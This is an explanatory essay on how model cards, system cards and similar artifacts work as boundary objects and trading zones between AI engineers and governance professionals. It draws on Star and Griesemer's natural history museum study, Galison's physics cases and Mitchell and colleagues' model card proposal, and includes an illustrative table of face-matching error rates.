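# How shared documents connect AI engineers and governance professionals

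## How groups cooperate through objects they understand differently

AI engineers, including safety researchers at AI companies, build, train and test AI systems. Governance professionals are the regulators, lawyers, auditors, policy staff and civil-society analysts who set or enforce rules for those systems. The two groups worry about many of the same dangers, but their jobs require different knowledge. An engineer needs to know what a model does under particular conditions, how often it fails, and whether a change in training would fix the failure. A regulator or litigator is more likely to need to know what the developer promised, what its staff knew at release, whether a rule applies, and who is responsible for a breach.

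AI engineers and governance professionals communicate mostly through documents. A governance professional usually cannot inspect the model itself, because the company holds the training data, the internal test logs and the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves). Many would lack the skills to use that access anyway. Auditors also need something to audit against, and courts need admissible evidence, and a conversation with an engineer serves neither purpose well. So developers write model cards, which are short standard documents on one model's intended uses, test results and limits. For major models they also publish system cards, which are long reports on safety tests, risks and safeguards. Other people compile risk taxonomies, which classify the harms AI may cause, and incident databases, which collect and index reports of harm or near-harm. The word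 "artifact" covers all of these, and any other form, classification or tool that more than one group uses.

An engineer and a lawyer can read the same artifact and understand it differently. This is sometimes harmless, and may even be why the artifact works, but sometimes it means that neither has learned anything from the other. The difference between these cases matters for oversight, which is the ability of someone other than the developer to find a problem and bring about a change.

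Long before model cards existed, scholars who study how scientists work encountered a version of this problem and developed two ideas for thinking about it. One is the trading zone, a setting in which groups agree on an exchange without agreeing on what it means. The other is the boundary object, a thing that several groups use in different ways but that keeps enough common structure for them to work together. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer developed the idea of the boundary object from the records of a museum of animal specimens. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), they started from the claim that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation," which they took to be true of science as of any other work.

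### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Montague Alexander founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She was heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune and a serious amateur naturalist, and she contributed more than 20,000 specimens herself. She chose Joseph Grinnell, then an instructor at a polytechnic in Pasadena, as the museum's first director. The museum was meant for research from the start, and decades later its staff still took pride in a notice on the front door saying it had no public exhibits.

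Grinnell wanted to develop a theory of how environments themselves evolve. Darwin had named natural selection as the chief mechanism of adaptation but had said little about the environmental forces that drive it. Pelts alone were not much use for studying those forces. Grinnell also needed to know which species lived together at a given spot, at what time of day and in what season, and he needed the same information again years later, after the place had changed.

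Few of the others involved needed this. Alexander wanted a record of California's animals before development wiped them out. She read some evolutionary theory, but her letters show little interest in its content and a great deal of interest in how the staff preserved things. The amateur collectors also cared about conservation, wanted professional scientists to take them seriously, and enjoyed being outdoors. University administrators judged the museum by the money and prestige it brought in. When Alexander took offense at a letter from the university's president that seemed to value her work in dollars, Grinnell advised her to make allowances, since such men "don't know any better."

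Trappers wanted cash. Alexander complained to Grinnell that one of them, Knowles, had delivered animals with broken skulls, because it was nearly impossible to stop a trapper from hitting his catch on the head. Knowles also disliked the extra care the museum demanded in skinning. She still kept him on a little longer, hoping he would get a panther.

Grinnell standardized what these people did with a dead animal rather than trying to convert them to his theory. Collectors recorded the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a set format. A handout from his natural history course told students to number everything from one expedition in a single series, whether it was a nest, an egg or a road-kill. They were to give the altitude and county, put the contents of cheek pouches in small labeled envelopes, and "Attend minutely to proper punctuation." Above all, they were to write full notes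 even when the information looked worthless, because nobody can anticipate what a later researcher will need.

The notes mattered because of how the museum's scientists used them. From the specimens and notes for one area, they made a checklist of the species and subspecies living there. They then looked for groups of animals on the checklist that lived in only part of the area and mapped those groups, using the ranges of certain indicator species to set the borders. They also mapped physical conditions such as temperature and rainfall, and laid one map over the other. The condition whose boundary most closely matched the edge of a group's range became the leading candidate for what confined the group there.

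A collector could contribute to the first of these steps without having heard of the last. According to Star and Griesemer, the method worked across groups by "emphasizing how, and not what or why." People who disagreed about evolution, or had no view of it, could all write down an altitude. The demands also had to stay modest, because collectors were already camping in the wilderness, outwitting animals and bribing farmers. Grinnell would have lost his data if his instructions had got in the way of this work. Star and Griesemer compare his rules to a mesh that the collectors' work had to pass through to earn money or recognition, with holes wide enough for most of it to get through.

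The museum kept the skin and skull, so any later researcher with access could measure the animal again and compare the result with the record. But nobody can recover the place and date from a carcass, which is presumably part of why Grinnell was so strict about labels. He thought that writing them took "exceptional genius plus training" and was no job for an ordinary clerk. He complained that many errors in the published literature came from mistakes on labels, and that by then it was practically impossible to stop them. Errors in the record were therefore easy to find if a reader could check them against the specimen, and nearly permanent otherwise.

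### The definition and the four types

Star and Griesemer argue that, besides standard methods, the museum needed objects that are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites." These boundary objects may be physical or abstract. The shared version is loose, or "weakly structured," while each group's working version is strict.

The boundary objects at Berkeley emerged as the groups worked together, and no one person engineered them. This part of the account fits AI less well, since companies and regulators design their documents deliberately. *Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016), a review of the later literature, reports a distinction made by two organization researchers, Levina and Vaast. They separate designated boundary objects, which managers promote as bridges between groups, from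 boundary objects in use, which people in the different groups actually find useful. A newly invented document for AI can only be a designated boundary object, and whether it becomes one in use depends on what people do with it.

Star and Griesemer found four types of shared object in the museum's records. The simplest is the *repository*, an ordered collection of things with a standard index, such as the museum itself or any library. People with different purposes can each take what they need without first negotiating over those purposes. An incident database is an AI counterpart, since an engineer looking for a failure pattern and a lawyer looking for a precedent can search the same reports.

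An *ideal type* is a description that is useful because it fits no single case exactly. In the museum, the species was an ideal type. No actual bird is "the" song sparrow, but the concept let collectors and theorists talk about the same thing at different levels of abstraction. Ideal types leave out local detail. The categories of a risk taxonomy are similar. "Misinformation" does not describe any particular event very well, but people can apply it to a great many events.

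In the type that Star and Griesemer call *coincident boundaries*, groups share an outline but fill it with different contents. At Berkeley the outline was the state of California. Collectors and conservationists drew maps that looked like ordinary road maps, with campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists drew the same borders but filled them with shaded "life zones," an ecological abstraction. The outline suited the university, which had a mandate to serve the people of the state, and it gave Grinnell a natural laboratory of manageable size. A system card can work similarly if everyone agrees which model it covers, while the engineers fill that outline with test scores and the lawyers with duties and liabilities.

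Finally, a *standardized form* lets scattered people report in a common format. The museum's collectors, for example, filled out a form for each animal they captured. Such forms let information travel a long way without changing, but they leave out the uncertainties of the moment of capture. The closest equivalent in AI is the model card, which has fixed headings.

Star and Griesemer did not think the list was complete and expected real cases to mix the types. The museum they studied also mixed them, since it was a repository whose contents were sorted by species, came from inside the outline of California, and arrived with standardized forms.

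### Star's correction

By April 2016 the 1989 paper had more than 6,300 citations on Google Scholar, according to Huvila and colleagues, and scholars had applied the term "boundary object" to cancer, gender, water, musical scores and rooms. One researcher found that the paper itself served as a boundary object among a network of design researchers.

Much of this work relied on interpretive flexibility, meaning that one artifact can mean different things to different groups. Such flexibility is easy to find, because almost anything means different things to different people. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, the French version of "This Is Not a Boundary Object," Star (2010) objected that flexibility was only one of three components in the original model. The second is that the object's structure comes from the information needs and working arrangements of the groups that use it. The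 third is movement between loose, shared uses of the object and uses that one group has tailored to its own work.

The second component excludes many shared objects. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online guide to the concept, explains that for Star the groups must need to collaborate, with different interests but a common "information and work requirement." The 1989 paper includes a story about two groups without that need. On an expedition to Mongolia, fossil hunters found that local people valued the same fossil beds. The locals used the fossils for geomancy and sometimes dissolved them in liquid and drank them. They also guarded the beds well against foraging paleontologists. Star and Griesemer tell the story to illustrate how differently two groups can value the same thing. By Star's later standard, the fossils would not seem to qualify as a boundary object, since the two groups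 had no joint work to do and each mainly wanted the other to keep away.

The same could easily happen with an AI document. Suppose an engineer reads a system card as proof of careful testing, a campaigner reads it as an admission of danger, and neither does anything with it that the other relies on. The system card then has plenty of interpretive flexibility, but it is not a boundary object in Star's sense.

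So no one can tell whether a document is a boundary object by looking at the document alone. Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner and frequent co-author, writes in his preface to Star (2017), *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*, a German collection of her papers, that for her the real question was *when* something is a boundary object. A system card might be one while an outside auditor is using it to decide what to test, and stop being one when the auditor leaves.

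Star also thought the concept fails when the groups are too large and varied, or too small and alike, according to Huvila and colleagues' summary of her work. This makes it hard to apply to "AI engineers" and "governance professionals" in general, because both categories are very large. It is easier to apply to a particular safety team and a particular agency that wants something from that team.

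The third component, the movement between loose and strict use, is the one Star thought readers had most often confused with interpretive flexibility. Flexibility means that two groups see different things in one object, while the movement consists of people switching between loose and strict uses of it. Grinnell's biologists turned the outline of California that everyone recognized into a map of life zones, under rules that only they followed. They could still go back to the plain outline when they dealt with Alexander or a conservation club. Some of the results of their stricter work also reached the other groups. Amateurs who donated specimens got scientific classifications in exchange, and Grinnell was recording the sort of baseline that the conservation movement wanted.

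Suppose a developer's model card states that the model is not for medical advice. This statement is loose enough that probably everyone can agree to it. An engineer might turn it into a set of test questions and a maximum failure rate, while a hospital's lawyer might turn it into a contract term about who pays if a doctor relies on the model. Both stricter versions are legitimate, but they have little to do with each other. For oversight, it matters whether anything from them feeds back into the shared version. If the engineer's tests show that the model readily gives medical advice, and that result reaches the lawyer in a form that changes the contract, then the card has connected their work. Otherwise, each has used the card only to do what they would have done anyway.

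Looseness also has drawbacks. Huvila and colleagues' review includes a study by Westbrook and Finn of a network of agencies dealing with intimate partner violence. The agencies had different priorities, and gaps between their policies and the relevant laws put survivors at risk.

An obvious remedy is to make everyone use the strict version. In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes from the 2010 article, Star wrote that people, "often administrators or regulatory agencies," try over time to control the back-and-forth and make the loose and strict sides of the object equivalent. When they succeed, the boundary object becomes a standard. (Where groups have not yet settled on any common structure, Charlotte Lee's term "boundary negotiating artifacts" may fit better.) A standard always leaves some cases out. According to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, the next part of the online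 guide, Star imagined a cycle in which new boundary objects form around those cases. She had a personal interest in them. Bowker recalls that her favorite category was "not elsewhere classified," and that one of her best-known papers is about being allergic to onions in restaurants whose routines make no allowance for it. A standard form for AI risks will presumably also miss some harms, and someone will have to notice them.

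### Who gains from the design

Isto Huvila, the lead author of the 2016 review, had earlier studied how archaeologists produce their reports, and in 2011 he drew a harsher conclusion about boundary objects. He wrote that creating or reshaping one is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention," a line quoted in the same guide. Hegemony here means that one group gets its own way of seeing things accepted as the common one. Whoever writes a report decides what to include and how to describe it, and everyone who later relies on the report works within those decisions, often without noticing them.

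Chris Kimble, Corinne Grenier and Karine Goglio-Primard reached a related but more measured view in *Innovation and Knowledge Sharing Across Professional Boundaries* (2010). They compared two groups of IT professionals with a network of healthcare professionals, and looked at the brokers who carry knowledge between groups and choose which object to carry it with. Some brokers chose an object to achieve a balance between the parties, and others to control what the parties did. As Huvila and colleagues describe the argument, a broker may exert this control quietly, by using the object to restrict the flow of information or to give one group's expertise more recognition than another's.

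In their 1989 paper, Star and Griesemer reacted against an earlier model, from Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, in which a scientist recruits allies by recasting their interests so that they can only be pursued through the scientist's own project. They thought this model described events from a single point of view. At Berkeley, several people were recruiting allies at once. Grinnell set the rules for field notes, but he needed Alexander's approval before each expedition, and she hired and fired the staff. The university tolerated her authority because she paid for the museum. Star and Griesemer concluded that protocols which merely impose one group's vision on the rest "are sure to fail."

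That last claim looks too optimistic. Colonial governments imposed their own weights and measures on the people they ruled. Bowker and Star later excluded this example by limiting the concept to groups that are relatively equal. This is a reasonable way to keep the definition tidy, but it means that calling something a boundary object already assumes the groups have relatively equal power, so the label cannot be evidence that no group dominates another.

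Star and Griesemer also acknowledged limits that their critics sometimes overlook. They admitted to a "managerial bias," because the university had kept the director's and patron's papers in its central archives, while the collectors' records were scattered. They listed imposition, coercion and silencing among the other ways of handling conflicting concerns, and in a note they thanked an anonymous referee for pressing them on the limits of cooperation. The paper doesn't explain how people inside an apparently cooperative arrangement could tell that one side has little choice.

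Huvila's "always" is hard to refute, and for the same reason it does not distinguish one case from another. Grinnell's notebook was certainly an attempt to make other people serve his theory, but it also required very little of the collectors, and they could stop. It is more useful to ask what each group could withhold. The collectors could withhold specimens and Alexander could withhold money, so Grinnell had to design something they would accept.

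Grinnell wrote a form for other people to fill in, and he used the information they recorded. Many AI documents are produced differently. The company behind a model card or system card often chooses the headings and also supplies the answers, and the governance professional receives the finished document and may have no way to examine the model. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label a specimen "is just dead meat"; a system card reader who cannot test the model has the opposite problem, a label without a specimen. How much this matters depends on what the reader can withhold from the company. A regulator who can block a sale, or a large customer who will not buy without further tests, is in something like Alexander's position, but someone who has only downloaded the PDF is not.

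## How groups trade without a common language

Physicists often rely on results they could not have produced themselves. Few theorists could run a particle detector, and few experimenters could prove that the theory behind a prediction is consistent. In *Trading Zone*, a chapter drawn from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, the historian of science Peter Galison divides twentieth-century physics into three "subcultures" of theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. They had separate journals and conferences, and they often disagreed about what it took to show that something exists. Galison wanted to know how physics held together despite these divisions.

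The most influential account of science at the time made this hard to explain. Thomas Kuhn had argued that a scientific community works within a shared framework, or paradigm, and that nobody can fully translate the claims of one paradigm into the terms of another. "Mass" in Newton's physics and "mass" in Einstein's would be different concepts with the same name. The experimenters Galison studied did not seem to experience such breaks. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, they went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison hoped that steady work in one subculture could carry physics through an upheaval in another.

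But this made the problem worse. By Kuhn's own tests, the three subcultures counted as separate communities with separate beliefs, so translation now seemed to fail between colleagues in the same building as well as between generations. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) recalls wanting a picture like a New England stone wall but getting "fragile, delaminating plywood." He found a solution in studies of people who trade across a border without sharing a language.

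### Agreeing on the exchange and little else

Two people who swap a salt shaker for a statuette have to agree to the trade, but not on whether the statuette is a sacred object or an ornament, or on what either of them will do with the goods afterwards. Galison calls this "incomplete coordination," and a trading zone is a setting where it happens. The two sides share only a thin description of the object, which leaves out most of what it means to each.

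Galison retells a case that the anthropologist Michael Taussig described in Colombia's Cauca valley. Some peasants there believed that if a godparent hid a peso note in one hand while the priest baptized a child, the note would receive the blessing and the name instead of the child. The owner later spent the note, quietly calling its name three times, and expected it to come back with other notes from the pocket of whoever had accepted it. A shopkeeper who took it for eggs saw an ordinary sale. Galison tells the story to show how smoothly people with incompatible beliefs can trade. It also shows a danger in thin agreement, since a shopkeeper who had shared the peasants' belief would presumably have refused the note.

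Scientists can also argue productively when they share few assumptions. In the early 1900s, Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham held that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, while Einstein started from clocks and rulers and made no such assumption. Kaufmann and Bucherer measured how electric and magnetic fields deflected fast electrons, and all three theorists accepted that the measurements bore on their theories. When Kaufmann's results went against his theory, Lorentz wrote that he was at a loss ("at the end of my Latin"). Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but he did not dismiss it as measuring some other kind of mass.

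Groups that keep trading tend to develop a language for it. The simplest kind is a jargon, which is a few shared terms. A pidgin is a simplified language that speakers build from parts of at least two others. It becomes a creole when it is rich enough for children to learn as their native language. The Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea, for instance, used a simplified version of their own language to trade pots and sea products for game. Under British rule, the colonial police, many of whom were not native speakers, adopted and expanded it. They often arrested men of high standing, who brought "Police Motu" home from prison and gave it some prestige.

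Biochemistry is Galison's example of a scientific creole. It began as a mixture of terms and methods from two fields, and students can now grow up in it. Not every such mixture becomes a creole. Some Korean-English pidgins vanished when the Korean War ended, and "neutronics," which nuclear scientists and engineers hoped would flourish after 1945, more or less disappeared.

### Radar

Late in 1940, a group of physicists and engineers set up a radar laboratory in room 4-133 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They sat according to the part of the radar set they worked on. A physicist from Yale and an engineer who had recorded sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer worked in the corner for the display. One physicist at the laboratory argued for this kind of mixing, saying that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread."

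Sitting together did not solve the main technical problem. Radio engineers had simple rules for working out what a circuit would do, but these rules work only when the radio waves are much longer than the components. Microwaves are about as long as the components, so their energy radiates away from ordinary wires and resistors. The laboratory had to send it through hollow metal pipes instead. The physicists could describe the waves in a pipe with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but solving those equations for every bend and junction was far too complicated for anyone who had to build a working set.

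The theorist Julian Schwinger and his colleagues got around this with an old engineering trick, the equivalent circuit. An engineer who wants to know how a loudspeaker will affect the rest of a system can replace it on paper with a few electrical components that respond in the same way, and ignore its moving parts. Schwinger's group worked out the fields for a piece of microwave pipe and expressed the result as an equivalent circuit, which engineers could put into their usual algebra without using Maxwell's equations.

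Galison insists that this was not translation, because neither side's language had words for the new objects beforehand. He says the physicists supplied most of the vocabulary of the new pidgin. In *What can particle physicists count on?*, Galison (1999) writes that the engineers supplied its grammar, the rules for combining the parts. By the end of the war it was recognizable as a new field, microwave physics, which students could learn without coming from either of the old ones.

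Theorists have also deliberately simplified their language for outsiders. In the 1960s, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published a two-volume textbook on quantum theory. The first volume, for experimenters, gives rules for drawing diagrams and turning them into predictions, and the second gives theorists the proofs. The same symbol stands for a single particle's wave function in the first volume and for a field that creates and destroys particles in the second. Galison calls the language of the first volume "out-talk." He denies that it is a lesser version of the theorists' own language, since some of its calculations are more elaborate than the proofs.

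A system card is also out-talk, but its reader often has no way to test it. An experimenter who used Bjorken and Drell's rules could compare the prediction with detector data, and a radar engineer could build the component and measure the signal. Both could safely skip the theory because they would find out if the out-talk had misled them.

### One disputed number

Mathematicians had struggled since the late nineteenth century to count the curves of a given type that fit on a certain geometric surface. They found 2,875 curves of the simplest type and, in 1986, 609,250 of the second. They expected the third type to be much harder to count. Two Norwegian mathematicians tried using a cheap computer, and by 1990, according to Galison's dating, they had an answer of 2,682,549,425.

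Meanwhile, some physicists had arrived at the same kind of problem from string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. Their method involved how one string scatters off another, and it meant almost nothing to the mathematicians, who tried to dismiss them. The physicists replied that within hours they could supply the third number, the fourth, the fifth and even the tenth. Their third number was 317,206,375, less than an eighth of the Norwegians' figure.

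Neither group could follow the other's reasoning well enough to find a mistake in it. But they had different counts of the same curves, so at least one group had to be wrong. The Norwegians soon found an error in their program, and after fixing it they also got 317,206,375. Galison describes that number as the smallest imaginable trading zone. It grew, and within a few years the two fields had joint papers, conferences and graduate programs.

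So people who can't follow each other's methods can still correct each other where their results have to match. This is encouraging for governance professionals, most of whom will never fully understand an engineer's methods. But the correction in this case depended on unusually good conditions. The answer was exact, and the two methods were so different that they were very unlikely to produce the same nine-digit number by accident. The mismatch showed only that somebody had made a mistake, and finding it took people who had access to the program and were willing to look.

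Suppose a developer reports that its model gives dangerous instructions in 2 percent of tests, and an outside laboratory gets 15 percent. A lawyer with no training in machine learning can see that these figures conflict and can demand an explanation. But the difference could have many innocent explanations. The laboratory may have tested a different version of the model, phrased its questions differently or counted borderline answers as failures. The conflict indicates a problem only if the two sides have settled these matters well enough that their results should agree.

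### Unequal partners

The mathematicians and the string theorists had similar prestige, and neither group could give the other orders. One objection to the idea of trade between groups is that the word "trade" suggests a voluntary deal between equals, and many exchanges are not voluntary or equal.

Galison uses the radar laboratory to show that a lower-ranked group can still change how a higher-ranked one thinks. Physicists from the most powerful universities controlled the program, and radio engineers had ranked far below them before the war. Yet the engineers taught the physicist Schwinger to ignore whatever does not affect the relation between input and output. He later took the same approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, and it helped him get finite predictions from it. Galison doubts that one side is ever quite so dominant that the other contributes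 nothing, though he allows that this is possible in principle. He notes that enslaved people dramatically changed even the cultures that enslaved them.

 But influence is different from the power to refuse or correct. Enslaved people changed their owners' culture and remained enslaved.

*Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) restates a 2007 scheme that sorts trading zones by how much coercion brings the groups together and by whether the groups merge or keep their own cultures. Willing partners who merge form an inter-language zone, and the paper's model for this is biochemistry. Willing partners who keep their own cultures form a "fractionated" zone, so called because they share only a fraction of their worlds. They may share a boundary object, like the specimens in the Berkeley museum, or some of them may learn to talk like the other group without doing its work.

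In an "enforced" zone, coercion brings the groups together but they stay distinct. Galley slaves, for example, can pull on an oar without knowing that they are moving a ship. In the remaining kind, "subversive," the dominant culture absorbs the other. Littlefield, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2014) warned in *Contextualizing neuro-collaborations* that collaborations like theirs could go this way and end up as simply neuroscience. They had worked for five years on a brain-scanning study of lie detection, in a team of social scientists, a humanist and a neuroscientist.

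A document that an AI company files only because the law requires it probably belongs in the enforced kind. The scheme measures how much coercion there is but not who applies it, and with AI both sides can apply it. A regulator may compel a company to file a report, while the company controls nearly everything the regulator can learn about the model.

Collins and colleagues also explain why compulsion often produces so little understanding. A contractor can install a seismometer to specification without knowing that it stands next to a gravitational-wave detector, because only the customer has to understand its purpose. This works when the customer can specify everything in advance. The Cardiff members of the team once hired a software firm to build a program for their experiments, expecting the firm to adapt as it came to understand their needs. The firm did what the contract specified and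 charged extra for changes, so they eventually hired their own programmer. A regulator who lists the headings of a required report is in a similar position. The company can fill in every heading without covering a type of failure that the regulator did not know about when writing the list.

### People who can talk to both sides

Hiring the programmer brought the missing expertise into the research team. Another solution is for someone on one side to learn the other side's language. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) calls fluency in the language of a specialist field "interactional expertise". A person can acquire it by spending a long time in conversation with specialists, without doing their work. The ability to do the work is called "contributory expertise".

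Harry Collins, a sociologist, acquired his expertise among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project that was building detectors four kilometers long. Drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins maintained that the team did not know enough about noise to build the detectors with confidence. Barish replied that a 40-meter prototype had already got the noise low enough, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration that the large detectors would need in order to get enough light. It had not. Asked whether the new configuration could add noise of its own, Barish said "Of course," although he considered such noise a matter of hard work rather than a fundamental obstacle.

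Collins had found the gap between what the team had tested and what it was going to build, though he did not win the argument. A governance professional needs to be able to ask the same sort of question about AI. If a company tested a model as a plain chatbot but plans to sell it with access to email and a web browser, the test results may not cover the product.

This kind of fluency is hard to get. After nearly a decade with the physicists, Collins passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from a real physicist's, though the rules excluded mathematics. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of science easily makes readers feel they understand it when they don't. They suggest that people who claim interactional expertise ask themselves what kinds of questions they couldn't answer, which also seems a good exercise after reading a well-written system card.

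Collins and Evans give managers of technical projects, peer reviewers and high-level journalists as examples of people with interactional expertise. In AI governance, the most likely candidates are technical staff at regulators, specialist auditors and reporters, and policy staff who work beside a company's safety researchers. An agency could also send someone to spend time with engineers and report back on how they think, as gravitational-wave physicists did with astronomers. Or it could hire a former engineer, whose knowledge would be deeper at first. But Collins and Evans suspect that fluency decays without regular contact with practitioners, and a former engineer's knowledge may go out of date quickly because AI changes so fast.

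Engineers also have some learning to do. Collins and Evans describe a well-known case in which sheep farmers had practical knowledge relevant to a scientific question. They hold the scientists responsible for learning enough about sheep farming to understand what the farmers knew. Similarly, an engineer who does not understand what a court will treat as a promise may accidentally write one into a model card.

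### Four questions for a shared document

Trading zones also form outside science. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's research on disputes over water in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests had irreconcilable values and early meetings "exploded." The groups kept their values but still negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) examines a looser case, the spread of "responsible innovation" among British scientists, social scientists and research funders. It quotes the scholar Nerlich's observation that such buzzwords let people communicate "without however having to be too explicit about what they are saying."

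Both groups had found limited common ground, but a recommendation about water levels commits people to much more than a buzzword does. Galison considers it an open question why some disputes progress through a limited trading zone and others do not. For an AI document, it helps to ask what is fixed, what an outsider can check, who can change the document, and what happens when it reveals a problem.

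In the curve dispute, the definition of the curves was fixed, so the two answers had to agree. In an AI document, the fixed part might be the model version, the wording of a test or the definition of an incident. But people may have had to negotiate even the parts that seem most fixed. *Zones of (un)certainty*, a study of medical AI, for example, follows the annotators who turn uncertain and differing judgments into the "ground truth" that a system learns from.

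A fixed claim is of limited use to outsiders who can't check it. Outsiders may be able to repeat a test, compare two documents or trace a figure to its source, and each method would catch different errors. Finding that a company's report matches its earlier one, for example, is little evidence that either is accurate.

It matters who can change a document because errors and omissions will turn up. If only the developer can revise it, an outsider who finds a mistake has to persuade the developer to act, but the developer may be able to weaken the document if anyone can revise it. Whether old versions stay available also matters, because without them a reader can't tell that a promise has been removed.

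Finally, somebody has to act on what they learn from the document. The Norwegian mathematicians corrected their program, and the new answer replaced the old one. A company that learns of a wrong failure rate in its system card could correct the figure and go on selling the same model. The card would be more accurate, but the model's users would be no safer unless a customer, a regulator or a court acted on the new figure.

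## Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages for each model, similar to the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, presented it at a conference in January 2019.

At the time, the buyer of a face recognition system usually learned very little about how well it worked on different people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, than on others. These faults had become known only after release, when the people affected reported them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for such faults before release and publish what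 they found.

### The design

The proposed card has nine sections. The first gives basic details such as who built the model, which version it is, and where to send questions. The second describes the intended uses and those that are out of scope, an idea taken from the warning labels on food and toys. A section on factors names the kinds of people, equipment and surroundings that might change the results, and one on metrics explains how the developer measured errors. The rest cover the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and any remaining caveats.

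Developers might prefer to skip the factors section, where they should list the factors that probably matter and the ones they actually tested, and explain any difference. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. It lists race and skin type as potentially relevant but gives results only by age and gender, because those were the labels available in the photo collection. Readers can therefore see that results by race and skin type are missing.

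The choice of metric can favor one group over another. Someone who runs a surveillance system may care most about the people it misses, while the people under surveillance have more to fear from false matches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting every type of error and saying which ones the developer tried hardest to reduce.

Model cards were meant for many kinds of reader. Engineers would use them to compare models, companies to decide whether to adopt one, and policymakers to understand how a system might fail. People affected by a model's decisions might use its card to "pursue remedies." Mitchell and colleagues wrote that model reporting "will hold different meaning" for these groups, so they were counting on interpretive flexibility from the start.

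"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges weaknesses in the idea. A developer could keep its training data private and give only basic information about it. A card's accuracy would depend on the "integrity of the creator(s)," and, according to the paper, no standard format was likely to prevent misleading cards soon. The paper recommends using cards alongside other tools, such as third-party audits.

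### One row, three readers

People in other fields had already learned that averages can hide differences between groups. Car makers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug companies to break down clinical trial results by groups such as age, race and gender.

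Mitchell and colleagues also recall a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model card should therefore report results for combinations of characteristics as well as for each one separately.

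Suppose a bank wants to buy a model that compares a customer's selfie with the photo on an identity card. The developer tests it on 10,000 customers whose two pictures really do show the same person. The model accepts 9,750 of them, so the developer advertises 97.5 percent accuracy. These are invented numbers, but they show how the average can mislead:

| Group | Customers tested | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
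|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 4,500 | 45 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 4,500 | 90 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned men | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| Darker-skinned women | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 250 | 2.5% |

The model rejects one in five darker-skinned women, but they make up only 5 percent of the test, so they barely affect the overall error rate. Looking at gender or skin tone alone would reveal only part of the problem, because the error rate is 3.8 percent for all women and 11.5 percent for all darker-skinned customers.

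An engineer who saw the row for darker-skinned women would probably first ask whether the result could be due to chance. With 500 people tested, it almost certainly isn't, since the true rate is likely between 17 and 24 percent. If the developer had tested only 20 and the model had rejected four, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 42 percent. The engineer would then look for a cause, such as too few similar faces in the training data or poor exposure in dim light. A quick fix would be to accept weaker matches from everybody, but that would let more impostors through. The developer tested only genuine customers, so the table doesn't show how many.

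The bank's lawyer would compare the row with the contract. If the developer has promised 97.5 percent accuracy overall, the model meets that standard while failing 100 of these 500 women. The lawyer might ask for a separate promise for each group, and for the right to test again after every update. Once the bank has received the card, it would also struggle to argue later that it didn't know about the problem.

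A civil-rights analyst would notice that darker-skinned women are 20 times as likely to be rejected as lighter-skinned men, and would want to know what happens to them next. A rejected customer might lose only an hour taking her passport to a branch, or she might be unable to get her wages, which is much more serious. The table doesn't show these outcomes. The analyst might also ask about groups that have no row in the table, such as the elderly.

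All three readers use the same count, 100 rejections out of 500, and they don't need to agree on what it means. The count applies only to one version of the model, one set of photos and one setting for how close a match must be. If the developer changes any of these, the row is out of date, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with each release.

None of the three can tell from the card whether the count is right, so everyone depends on the developer's word unless someone else can repeat the test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend including publicly available test data, which is important for oversight. With the photos and access to the model, the analyst could hire someone to repeat the test and count the rejections.

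The paper's second sample card shows a real fault of this kind. It covers Perspective API, a Google-affiliated tool that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The card compares the first version, which performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian," with version five, whose results were much more even. This is good evidence that breaking down results can expose a fault. But because users had already noticed the problem and the team had already worked on it, the example provides no evidence that publishing a card leads anyone to fix a fault.

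### What developers filled in

Many model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on the site as of October 1, 2022. Only 32,111, or 43 percent, had a card, but these models accounted for about 90 percent of downloads.

A keyword search of the cards found that about 74 percent had a filled-in section on training, but only 17 percent had one on limitations, 15 percent on evaluation and 2 percent on environmental impact. About 85 percent of the environmental sections matched the text that automated training tools insert, so software apparently wrote most of them. Developers seem readier to supply information when it takes no effort.

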